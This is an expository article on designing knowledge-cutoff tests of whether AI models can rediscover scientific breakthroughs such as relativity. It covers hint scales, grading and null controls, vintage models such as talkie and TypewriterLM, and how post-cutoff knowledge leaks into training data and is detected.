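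Correcting old data can also reveal the answer. Another BACON program rediscovered the law of refraction, which relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface, but its makers had told it to examine the sines. Heeffer checked what it would have found in the measurements in Ptolemy's *Optics*, which scholars relied on for centuries. For light passing from air into water, Ptolemy's table fits the formula r = (33n − n²)/4 exactly, where r is the angle in the water in degrees and n is the angle in the air divided by ten. When the angle in the air is 80 degrees, the formula gives 50 degrees, whereas the sine law gives about 47.6. Somebody had evidently adjusted the figures so that each increase in r was half a degree smaller than the one before. A program that looked for the best fit to the historical data would have found the wrong law. Testers who replaced Ptolemy's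 figures with modern ones would remove an obstacle that the discoverers had to overcome.

### A scale of help

Since some help is unavoidable, testers can vary it and report how much a system needed. For special relativity with a 1901 cutoff, the scale might look like this:

| What the testers provide | What remains to be discovered |
|---|---|
| The literature, with no question | Which problem matters, which assumption is wrong, what should replace it, and what follows |
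| A field: "What is unsatisfactory about the physics of moving magnets and light?" | The particular problem, and everything after it |
| A puzzle: "Why did Michelson and Morley find no difference?" | The wrong assumption, its replacement and the consequences |
| "One of these three assumptions is false" | Which one it is, its replacement and the consequences |
| "Explain why moving clocks run slow" | A theory that accounts for a known effect |
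| Einstein's two postulates | The mathematical derivation |

The three assumptions in the fourth row could be Einstein's two postulates and the older belief that all observers agree on which distant events happen at the same time. These cannot all be true. A system that guesses has a one in three chance of picking the third as the one to reject, so the choice alone is weak evidence. The system must also explain how observers can disagree about time without contradicting one another. The last row leaves no concept to find, and the derivation is a standard exercise for physics students.

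A tester could start at the top and move down a row whenever the system fails, using a fresh copy of the system each time so that earlier questions don't influence later answers. This would put Evans's idea of counting hints into practice. It would also test the ability to make general proposals from tiny hints, which Wolf lists among the abilities worth measuring.

The same scale applies to general relativity. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, independent researcher Michael Hla gave his model the thought experiment about an accelerating lift. This hint gives a model with a pre-1900 cutoff much of the equivalence principle, but the model still has to discover the connection with curved spacetime.

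### Scoring the answer

Searching an answer for telling phrases is the easiest way to score it, but this would pass Poincaré, who wrote in 1902 that there is no absolute time and still kept the ether. It would also fail a system that stated the right theory in unexpected words.

A model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can recognise a paraphrase. But it has been trained on modern textbooks, so it may interpret a vague remark about light and clocks as relativity and fill in the missing steps itself. A more specific marking scheme reduces this risk. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the main finding of each target paper into smaller discoveries that a judge can look for separately. In a test on relativity, testers would have to leave out any smaller discoveries published before the cutoff. Otherwise, a system could earn points for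 stating that moving objects shrink, which it had learned from Lorentz's work.

Grading can also be too harsh. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests and found real physics errors in only 12. The rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, ambiguous definitions, incorrect reference answers or grading mistakes. After corrections, some scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. These questions had known answers, so grading them should be easier than grading an unfamiliar theory.

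Numerical predictions leave less room for interpretation, but a system can guess them. Doubling Einstein's 1911 value for the bending of starlight gives the right answer, and doubling is one of the first changes anyone would try. Testers should therefore make the system commit to one figure.

Benrimoh and colleagues propose formal equivalence as the standard. Two theories are formally equivalent if a translation between their terms turns each theory's claims into consequences of the other. For example, Werner Heisenberg's 1925 version of quantum mechanics used arrays of numbers and Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 version used waves, but Schrödinger and others soon showed that the two gave the same results. A judge who compared the wording or the equations line by line would have missed this.

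Proving equivalence takes expert work and is possible only when the system has produced a complete theory. Software can check some of the proofs, but Shalyt and colleagues point out that proof checkers such as Lean establish what follows from axioms and are not designed to detect that the axioms need replacing. Experts would still have to decide whether the system's starting assumptions amount to the new idea. They would also have to be careful with the rule that a broader theory passes, because a theory with enough adjustable parts can include relativity as a special case along with hundreds of wrong theories, without indicating which is correct.

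### One hundred attempts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question produces different answers each time. This makes it easy to generate many answers and publish the best one.

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain an apt phrase by luck. The probability that a given answer does not contain one is 0.95. If the answers are independent, the probability that none of 100 answers contains one is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.006. The probability of at least one lucky answer is therefore

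1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994,

or about 99%. Even 14 answers are more likely than not to include one. To bring the risk for 100 answers down to 5%, testers would need a criterion that a lucky answer meets only about once in 2,000 attempts.

The number of successes is more informative than the best answer. Testers can estimate how often the phrase appears by luck by searching for it in the model's answers to unrelated questions. If that rate is 5%, luck can explain 5 successes in 100 answers, but it would produce 11 or more only about 1% of the time. This calculation is approximate because answers from one model tend to resemble each other. Testers should therefore also vary the wording of the question.

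Someone who picks the best of 100 answers also contributes knowledge that the system may lack. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani use Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible book of a certain length to illustrate the problem of searching without knowing what to look for. One of the books might give the final equation of physics, but a visitor would have no way to recognise it. Shalyt and colleagues similarly argue that, with AI, producing new ideas is easy and judging which are worth pursuing is harder.

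Testers can measure this judgement by letting the system write 100 answers and making it submit one. If it chooses at random, it will submit a lucky answer 5% of the time, the same as if it had written only one. If it does much better over many questions, it can both produce and recognise good answers. Testers should fix the number of attempts before they start and report all results, including failures.

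### Controls

Testers also need to know how easily their scoring accepts a bad answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an extreme example from the study of chaotic systems, where researchers look for simplified descriptions whose future values can be predicted from their current ones. A description that represents every state as zero is perfectly predictable but contains no information about the system. It passed the test on 124 of 129 published systems. When the researchers also required descriptions to preserve certain measurable quantities, the all-zero description failed on all 129.

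The paper defines a test's null acceptance rate as the share of empty candidates that the test accepts. In a knowledge-cutoff test, one could measure this by mixing deliberately bad answers with the system's own, without telling the judge which are which. Some bad answers could use the vocabulary of relativity without a coherent argument. Others could be correct answers weakened until they claim almost nothing, such as "measurements of time may sometimes depend on motion". The judge should also see Einstein's argument rewritten in unfamiliar notation, to check that it accepts a correct answer, since a judge that rejects everything would have a null acceptance rate of zero.

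Rejected theories of the period make harder controls, because competent physicists believed them. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, still believed in the ether after the Michelson–Morley experiment. Testers could slip Lorentz's ether theory in among the answers. A judge that checks only whether an answer explains the experiment would accept it.

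Testers should also give the system decoy questions whose correct answers require no new theory, such as questions about the orbit of Uranus or the Moon's irregular motion. They could present the Moon's motion together with Mercury's without indicating which one requires new physics.

A judge that rejects all the decoys may still accept wrong answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found this when testing labels for features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model that researchers associate with particular concepts. The standard test rejected all 16 meaningless features. But when the researchers removed the features it had accepted, they found an effect specific to the concept in only 45% of cases.

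Testers can check a theory in a corresponding way by asking for a consequence that the original question did not mention. After a system has submitted its version of special relativity, they could ask what changes in a body at rest when it sends out equal flashes of light in opposite directions. Einstein answered this in a second paper in September 1905. The body loses mass equal to the energy of the light divided by c², a result now known as E = mc². The question cannot help the system find the theory, because it has already submitted one. A system that has only picked up the right phrases will struggle to derive the answer.

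## How capable are models trained only on old text?

A vintage model may fail to reach relativity simply because it is a weak model. The largest public one, talkie, does about as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL on a standard test of everyday reasoning, and somewhat better on school science. Its developers had far less text than developers who train on the web, and much of what they had was badly scanned.

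### Building talkie

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because US copyright has expired on works published through 1930. The training text came to 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, which matches a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. Talkie can't be used to test whether a model could rediscover general relativity, because the theory had been in print for 15 years by the cutoff.

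Post-training was harder without modern material. Existing example conversations come from people today or from modern chatbots, and they would have taught talkie modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant talks. Levine and colleagues instead took questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, rate talkie's answers to a range of requests, and trained talkie to give the kind of answer that rated higher. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. A last round of training used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Some modern influence still got in. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote listicles after going through this process.

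This training taught talkie to summarise, answer requests and hold a conversation, but did not include the long practice on hard mathematics and science problems that developers now give their reasoning models. Talkie also has a short context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf* lists a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so talkie cannot process most scientific papers whole.

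### The modern twin

To measure the effect of training on old text, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computing, on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Talkie did about as well as the twin on language understanding and arithmetic, but clearly worse on tests of knowledge. That comparison is partly unfair because many of the questions concern things that happened after 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

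The remaining half does not measure the effect of the cutoff alone. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scanning and a different mix of subjects contribute to it. For example, web pages explain how to fix a tap, which 1920s law reports rarely do. The team also cautions users, in the notes to the talkie software, that the two sets of text differ in more than date.

On questions about the past, talkie can outperform its twin. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions for *Chronologic*, based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. In one version of the test, they compared the probability a model gave to the real answer from a period source with the probabilities it gave to wrong or anachronistic answers. Before post-training, talkie favoured the real answer on 44% of the questions about knowledge and inference, compared with 34% for its twin and 38% for Qwen 2.5, a modern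 model with 72 billion parameters. These probabilities depend on wording as well as content, which helps a model trained only on old prose.

When the models had to write their own answers, talkie's post-trained version scored only 22.6% on the knowledge questions, slightly below a modern model with about half as many parameters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%. Many of these questions came from reference books and school textbooks of talkie's period. The written version of the test is the more relevant one, because in a knowledge-cutoff test the system has to write out a theory. A model that cannot reliably state or apply the textbook knowledge of its time has little chance of improving on it.

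### The cost of bad scanning

Publishers in 1930 had no digital files, so every document in talkie's training data is a transcription of a printed page. Libraries mostly transcribe with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text. It works well on clean pages with simple layouts and poorly on much else. In a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues reproduce, OCR transcribed "everything" as "everytliinff".

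Levine and colleagues measured the damage from transcription errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. Averaged over 63 tests, a model trained on conventional OCR text had only 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning, which corrects or deletes typical errors, raised this to about 70%. They describe learning efficiency as performance for a given amount of computing but do not give the formula, so the figures show that transcription quality matters a great deal, but not how much better talkie would be with clean text.

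Newer transcription programs built on modern language models make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old documents, which would expose a model trained on them to knowledge from after its cutoff. The talkie team is therefore developing its own OCR system for historical text and plans to retranscribe the whole collection.

### TypewriterLM

*A Language Model from 1913*, published in June 2026, describes TypewriterLM, a model whose cutoff suits a test on general relativity. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. That is not much text for a model of its size, so the developers went through it about 2.6 times, for a total of 140 billion tokens. Models learn nearly as much from the first few repeats as from new text, but later repeats help less.

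TypewriterLM's developers were stricter than the talkie team about post-training. Every answer in their training examples comes from a document published by 1913 and uses only words found in that document, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program discards any answer that breaks the rule. The restriction did little harm to TypewriterLM's answers. A model judge preferred them 46.5% of the time over those of GPT-1900, an independent researcher's model trained on answers that modern models wrote freely.

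The table compares versions without post-training. ARC has multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, divided into an easy set and a harder one. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Text up to | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) | HellaSwag in old prose (%) |
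|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

TypewriterLM barely beats guessing on the harder science questions, and Qwen3-4B does far better than talkie with less than a third of the parameters. The vintage models look better in the last column, for which the researchers selected HellaSwag scenes about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the style of the 1800s. On these scenes, GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 13 points to one, and Qwen3-4B was only two points ahead of talkie. Some of the vintage models' apparent weakness is therefore unfamiliarity with modern English,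 but no such adjustment is available for the science scores.

The same researchers asked the models about well-known historical events. After post-training, talkie gave the right year and some other correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, while TypewriterLM did so for at most 6.2%. Before post-training, talkie scored 2.9%. It had evidently learned far more in pretraining than it could produce when asked, so a discovery test may underestimate the knowledge of a vintage model that lacks good post-training.

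### Choosing the cutoff year

Testers who want to vary the cutoff need a series of models. Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne trained one such series, Ranke-4B, on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Few models have later cutoffs, because text from the following decades is mostly still in copyright and exists mainly on paper. One family of models trained on newspapers has cutoffs up to 1963, but at 110 million parameters each, they are too small to write out a theory. No model comparable to talkie exists for testing the discovery of the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953, or the invention of the web, which Evans wanted to test with a 1989 cutoff.

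After a gap, the next series start around 2000. These are "point-in-time" models, which finance researchers train so that they can test predictions of share prices the model hasn't already read about. They are the natural candidates for testing whether a model can rediscover breakthroughs in machine learning. The ChronoGPT series starts with a 1999 cutoff, early enough to test for the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012. Two newer series start in 2013, so they could be used only for later breakthroughs such as the transformer.

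Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text. Average scores on general tests varied only from 39.4% to 41.8%. An earlier cutoff evidently does little harm when the amount and type of text stay the same. This suggests that the quantity and condition of old text limit talkie and TypewriterLM more than its age does.

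But the DatedGPT models are weak too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including machine learning, they score about 23%, slightly worse than guessing, so they could hardly be expected to redesign a translation program.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, went further, with 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. They trained one model on web text in chronological order and saved a copy at the end of each year, the money-saving method that Evans had suggested. The drawback is that the copy from 2016 has seen only part of the trillion tokens. They conclude that avoiding later knowledge costs very little performance. Their results for the 2024 copy are more mixed than that:

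| Model | Average of seven tests (%) | PIQA, everyday physics (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues' 4B model, 2024 | 58.1 | 78.9 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 66.1 | 79.7 | 44.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 69.2 | 80.0 | 54.9 |

The gap nearly disappears for everyday physics but remains large for science questions, which are closer to what a discovery needs. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale, and the steady DatedGPT scores support that explanation.

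Their web-trained model also allows a rough comparison with talkie, because the two took similar amounts of computing to train. Training compute grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, and that product is 4.0 × 10²¹ for their model and 3.4 × 10²¹ for talkie. The two score almost the same on both sets of science questions, but on HellaSwag, which describes modern everyday scenes, the web-trained model scores 72% and talkie 50%. For simple science, training on old text seems to have worked about as well for talkie as training on the general web would have.

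### What the old text leaves out

Rediscovering relativity requires both general knowledge of science and the particular papers that raised the problem and supplied the tools. TypewriterLM's training text contains few of those papers. Harvard Library books make up 97.7% of the text, while the one collection devoted to scientific papers, from the Royal Society in London, contributes 70 million tokens, or 0.13%. The share of research papers is somewhat higher than that, because the Harvard collection includes some bound journals. But Michelson and Morley did not publish their ether experiment with the Royal Society, so the training text may cover it only in books.

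The cleaning rules probably also remove much of the physics. To remove scanning errors, the TypewriterLM developers discarded fragments with a high proportion of symbols or capital letters, and in the Harvard books they also dropped paragraphs under 100 characters. An equation on its own line fits both descriptions. Conventional OCR garbles most equations anyway, so a model may train on the sentences around Maxwell's equations but never on the equations in usable form.

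Language is a bigger obstacle for general relativity than for special relativity, as a few of the main sources show:

| Work | Original language | Available in English by the end of 1911? |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson and Morley's experiment, 1887 | English | Yes |
| Larmor's *Aether and Matter*, 1900 | English | Yes |
| Lorentz's final transformations, 1904 | English and Dutch | Yes |
| Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis*, 1902 | French | Yes, from 1905 |
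| Ricci and Levi-Civita's tensor calculus, 1901 | French | No |
| Einstein's special relativity, 1905 | German | No |
| Minkowski's lecture on spacetime, 1908 | German | No |
| Einstein on gravity and light, 1911 | German | No |

An English-only model with a 1904 cutoff could have most of the groundwork for special relativity. One with a 1911 cutoff would have to learn Einstein's early ideas second-hand from authors such as Gilbert Lewis and Richard Tolman, who wrote about relativity in English from 1909. It would lack the original statement of the equivalence principle and the mathematics that Einstein later needed. Physicists in 1911 could read German, so this model would have a disadvantage unrelated to its ability to reason.

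Developers could fix this by training on text in more languages. Harvard's collection contains 242 billion tokens in many languages, and TypewriterLM's developers kept about a fifth of them after selecting for language, date and scan quality. Levine and colleagues call adding other languages a high priority, though they would need people who can check the German and French sources.

Testers should also be able to check whether a given paper is in the training data. TypewriterLM's developers released its training text. As of May 2026, the talkie team had published three models but no training data, so outsiders cannot tell which journals talkie learned from.

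### How much old text there is

The supply of old text is small by current standards. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), a model anyone can download, was trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 170 times as many as talkie and more than 800 times as many as TypewriterLM's collection contains. Some of Inkling's tokens may not be text, because the model also handles other media. It uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, so by the same multiplication as before, its training took over 500 times as much computing as talkie's.

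Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text. They expect this to be enough to train a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in late 2022. They planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 (2020) first, in the summer of 2026. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, only slightly more than talkie, but it has 175 billion parameters and took about 15 times as much computing to train. So for this step, money and scan quality matter more than finding new text.

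There was no sign of the larger model by late October. Underwood and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version in September. Breen's website *Who does Talkie say it is?*, which shows how talkie describes itself when someone adjusts single neurons, runs on a model that also has 40 layers. TypewriterLM appears to be the newest vintage model with several billion parameters. Smaller ones have become cheap enough for hobbyists. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 340-million-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff that cost about $80. Oxford's Bodleian Libraries also have a project, *BodleianLLM*, to train open models on cultural heritage data for humanities research.

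Nobody yet has enough ready-to-use historical text to train a really large model, according to Wilkowski (2026) in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, a Polish article about a model with a 1913 cutoff. Wilkowski also notes that fluency and everyday usefulness depend partly on a model's size. The article gives an example of how such a model should respond: if asked what a computer is, it should answer that a computer is a person who does calculations.

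## How does later knowledge leak in, and how is it detected?

TypewriterLM's developers chose a cutoff of 1913, but when they asked the model when Czecho-Slovakia was founded, it correctly answered 1918. Such temporal leakage can come from mislabelled or altered documents, from the software that transcribes them, or from the modern models used in post-training.

Text can leak an answer without containing the test question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of forecasting whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model can learn the outcome from later articles. For a test on general relativity, one sentence about curved space in a 1925 astronomy textbook could give away the central idea.

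### Later text in old collections

The simplest cause is a wrong date. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Chinese model with an intended cutoff of 1840. Open collections of old Chinese books carry no publication dates, so Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This method wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu later prompted the resulting model with the reign names of the Qing emperors in order, up to the one in use in 1840. The model's most probable next character was the first character of the following reign name, which dates from 1851.

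Library catalogues are more reliable but still contain errors. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Among 3,978 documents from less certain sources, Kocur found 13 scans of modern editions from lending collections. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of them.

Web text has similar problems, which matter for tests on recent discoveries in machine learning. *Dated Data* (2024) compared how well modern models predicted versions of the same documents from different dates, and took the best-predicted version as a sign of the real cutoff. The cutoffs estimated this way often differed drastically from the stated ones, partly because the dates of web collections do not match the dates of the pages in them.

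An edition may contain later material even when the original work is correctly dated. In Liu's second, carefully cleaned corpus, one medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Translations cause the same problem when a library files them under the period of the original. Kocur found 79 translations still in copyright, along with 11 volumes of Marcel Proust in a Polish version from the late 1930s. Giving an English-language model Einstein's 1911 paper on gravity and light raises this problem too, because a well-known English translation appeared in 1923, in a volume that also contains his 1916 account of general relativity.

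TypewriterLM's answer about Czecho-Slovakia probably came from a serial, a publication issued in successive volumes. The catalogue may date every volume to the year the series began. *A Language Model from 1913* traces the answer to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which started in 1882, so its later volumes passed the date filter. The match is imperfect, since the volume says the republic was declared on 18 October 1918 and the model said 27 November. An earlier version of TypewriterLM also described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its developers found a passage about the act in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a serial that began in 1789. Scientific journals are serials too. *Nature* began in 1869, so a filter that relied on that date would let in its late 1919 issues discussing the eclipse results.

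Libraries and websites also add their own text to old documents. TypewriterLM's developers removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names and web addresses. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". The phrase contains no physics, but it shows that the filter missed some modern text.

### Modern models in the training process

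Newer scanning programs can insert modern facts, as Levine and colleagues found, because they rely partly on what the text probably says. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite* measured this effect by testing seven systems on 1,706 documents with deliberately altered text. The accuracy of conventional software fell by about 1%, while that of general-purpose models fell by up to 14% because they replaced what was on the page with more plausible text. This could spoil a relativity test if a modern model, reading a smudged copy of Einstein's 1911 paper, replaced his 0.83 arcseconds for the bending of starlight with the later value of 1.75.

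Later knowledge also enters through example answers written by modern models, such as those used for GPT-1900. Telling a modern model to write like a Victorian does not remove its modern assumptions. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several ordinary chatbots had more than one partial cutoff, and suggests that pretraining and post-training may have supplied knowledge up to different dates.

A model judge, such as the one that rated talkie's answers in post-training, can leak later knowledge through its ratings alone. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but training uses many choices. If the prompts included questions about light and moving clocks, a judge that rated answers higher when they resembled modern physics could gradually steer the model towards relativity. Talkie's developers have documented only an effect on style. They hope eventually to use vintage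 models as judges.

### What filters miss and what they discard

Talkie's developers filtered out documents containing runs of words that suggested a later date. Kocur describes this kind of filtering in more detail. The Polish filter looked for words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", publishers' marks such as ISBNs, and years after 1918 in phrases like "in the year 1925". Together with checks for duplicates and modern editions, it removed 3,733 documents, or about 2.5% of the text. The number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

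But old text can look modern. Kocur found "Stalin" as an ordinary surname in the 1914 press, a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968, and a humorous story from 1905 set in 1953. A scanning error had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia. Kocur therefore dropped some words from the filter and kept 249 documents that contained several late dates but mostly used older spelling.

The filter also missed later text that contained none of the listed words. Kocur read samples and found a pamphlet about negotiations in 1920, but identified 90 later works from library records only after training the models. These works included the Proust volumes and made up 0.04% of the text. Counting every work or translation by someone who lived past 1918 would raise the figure to 0.38%, although many of those works may be old enough to include.

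Relativity is especially hard to filter out by vocabulary. Einstein's 1905 paper discusses clocks, measuring rods, light and simultaneity, which physicists were already writing about in 1904. The filter for GPT-1900 rejects any document with an unmistakably later term such as "photon" or "spacetime", or with at least five references to years after 1900. An English translation of the 1905 paper could pass both checks.

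Cleaning can remove measurements as well as equations. Kocur's software drops most lines in which fewer than 55% of the words are alphabetic. These lines contained 52% of all the digits in the scanned text, so tables and price lists became scarcer. A corpus of physics journals would lose many tables of measurements in the same way. Liu's corpus lost 825 books because they could not be dated with confidence.

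Developers can't judge a filter by searching for the words it removes, because that only confirms that the filter ran. Liu searched the cleaned Chinese corpus for other signs of late writing and found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840. These books made up about 0.05% of the corpus, and Liu has no total for the later notes and prefaces scattered through it.

### Restricting the vocabulary

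A tokenizer divides text into tokens using a fixed list of words and word fragments. A ready-made tokenizer's list is drawn from modern text, so TypewriterLM's developers built their own from their historical collection. Kocur's tokenizer, built the same way for Polish, uses 93% more tokens than a modern Polish tokenizer for a set of later terms, but only 16% more for older ones. Building a historical tokenizer discards no documents, but it does not remove leaked facts, and a model can still assemble modern words from fragments.

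TypewriterLM's post-training rule is stricter. It limits answers to words from the source passage and a short list of common words, and any number in an answer must also appear in the passage. The checking program allows some changes of word ending and repairs scanning errors, such as a word split across two lines.

The rule restricts only words, and old words can express a modern idea. For example, a passage about ships' chronometers could contain every word needed to write "a moving clock runs slow". The rule also offers no protection if the source passage is misdated. Modern models are still involved too. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked for later knowledge. For a set of 287,860 examples, the developers trained TypewriterLM to write the questions but still used a model judge to choose which examples to keep.

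The restriction excludes useful answers that explain a passage in new words or bring in technical terms from another source. Someone proposing a new theory has to do both.

### Surprisal as a test for leaks

Developers can look for leaks by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. For a description of B bytes, where a byte is usually one letter or space, the surprisal in bits per byte is

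surprisal = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / (B ln 2),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn. A value of 1 means that the model gave each byte a probability of one half on average, and a value of 2 means one quarter.

If the cutoff has worked, surprisal should rise for events after it. TypewriterLM's developers tested this with HISTORY-EVENT, a set of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated 1700 to 2025. Before post-training, TypewriterLM's average surprisal rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.60 for events after it, and talkie's rose from 1.14 to 1.61. The modern model Llama 3.1 showed no such rise in the twentieth century. Levine and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the New York Times. Its surprisal rose most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled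 off.

Such averages can hide a small leak. If 1% of the later events had leaked and TypewriterLM predicted them as well as the earlier ones, the average for later events would fall by less than 0.004 bits per byte.

Surprisal also depends heavily on wording. In Kocur's largest model, "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, had a high surprisal of 8.17 bits per byte. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73, below the average for nineteenth-century terms, because each word was ordinary in 1900. "Curved space" might score low for the same reason, whether or not a model had trained on general relativity.

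Liu's results show that a rise in surprisal doesn't establish where a model's training data ends. Liu scored models on annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, which cover events from 1645 to 1911, and divided each model's surprisal by that of a modern reference model to adjust for the difficulty of the text. For Lüshi-1840, this relative surprisal was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. It showed almost no change for other modern models, but it rose by about 9% for an older model, even though that model's training collection contained the annals.

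Liu then trained two smaller models on nearly the same text. One had the 1840 cutoff, and the other also had court records and books from later decades, which added only 2.7% to the training text. Surprisal rose 33% for the first model and 16% for the second. The two began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added court records begin. Surprisal evidently reflects how well the training text covers the sources behind a description, so it is useful for comparing two versions of a model but poor at identifying an exact cutoff year. It also failed to detect the late books and notes Liu had found in the corpus.

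### Asking about later events

A more direct test is to ask the model about historical events. TypewriterLM's developers turned HISTORY-EVENT into questions, leaving out 196 events whose descriptions contained a year. They kept the 1,744 questions that the modern model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered correctly. Gemini then gave the vintage models' answers a strict score and a relaxed score. The strict score required the right year and a correct detail not given in the question, while the relaxed score required only the detail.

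In the table, correct answers about events before the cutoff reflect ordinary recall, and those about later events indicate leakage. Mr. Chatterbox is a small model trained on British texts from 1837 to 1899.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict (%) | Before cutoff, relaxed (%) | After cutoff, strict (%) | After cutoff, relaxed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
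| talkie, after post-training | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, before post-training | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, larger set of examples | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, smaller set of examples | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900, after post-training | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

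The low leakage scores partly reflect weak recall. TimeCapsuleLLM scores zero on events after its cutoff, but on the strict measure it also scores zero on earlier events, so the test can't show whether later documents leaked into its training data. Better recall can make a leak easier to detect. Talkie's relaxed leakage score tripled during post-training, but its relaxed score on earlier events rose sixfold. Post-training may have added some modern knowledge, or it may have let talkie express what it had already learned from leaked documents.

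Dividing the leakage score by the score on earlier events gives a rough correction. For TypewriterLM with the larger set of examples, the result is about 3% (0.6 divided by 20.3), five times the uncorrected figure. However, some of the correct answers about later events may be lucky guesses, and the two groups of events may differ in difficulty.

Levine and colleagues report that later knowledge leaked into talkie, although its strict score of 0.0% would suggest a clean cutoff. They show an answer that names Franklin D. Roosevelt as US president from 1933 and lists laws from his New Deal, his programme of economic reforms. In the text, they attribute this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, but in the caption they attribute the answer to the current version. They also say the current version has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the postwar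 division of Germany.

HISTORY-EVENT could miss this knowledge because a partly correct answer may fail the strict standard. For example, talkie dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, although Congress passed it in 1933. Chance also affects the result when a model's answers vary. In a previous run of the test, talkie correctly said that the New Deal began in 1933, but the published strict score is zero.

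The test also covers only the events on its list. A model trained on a leaked physics textbook could still fail every question about presidents and wars. Before using a model with a 1904 cutoff for a relativity test, testers should ask it about the physics of the following decades, including minor results and the people who found them. They should ask each question several times, again using a separate copy of the model.

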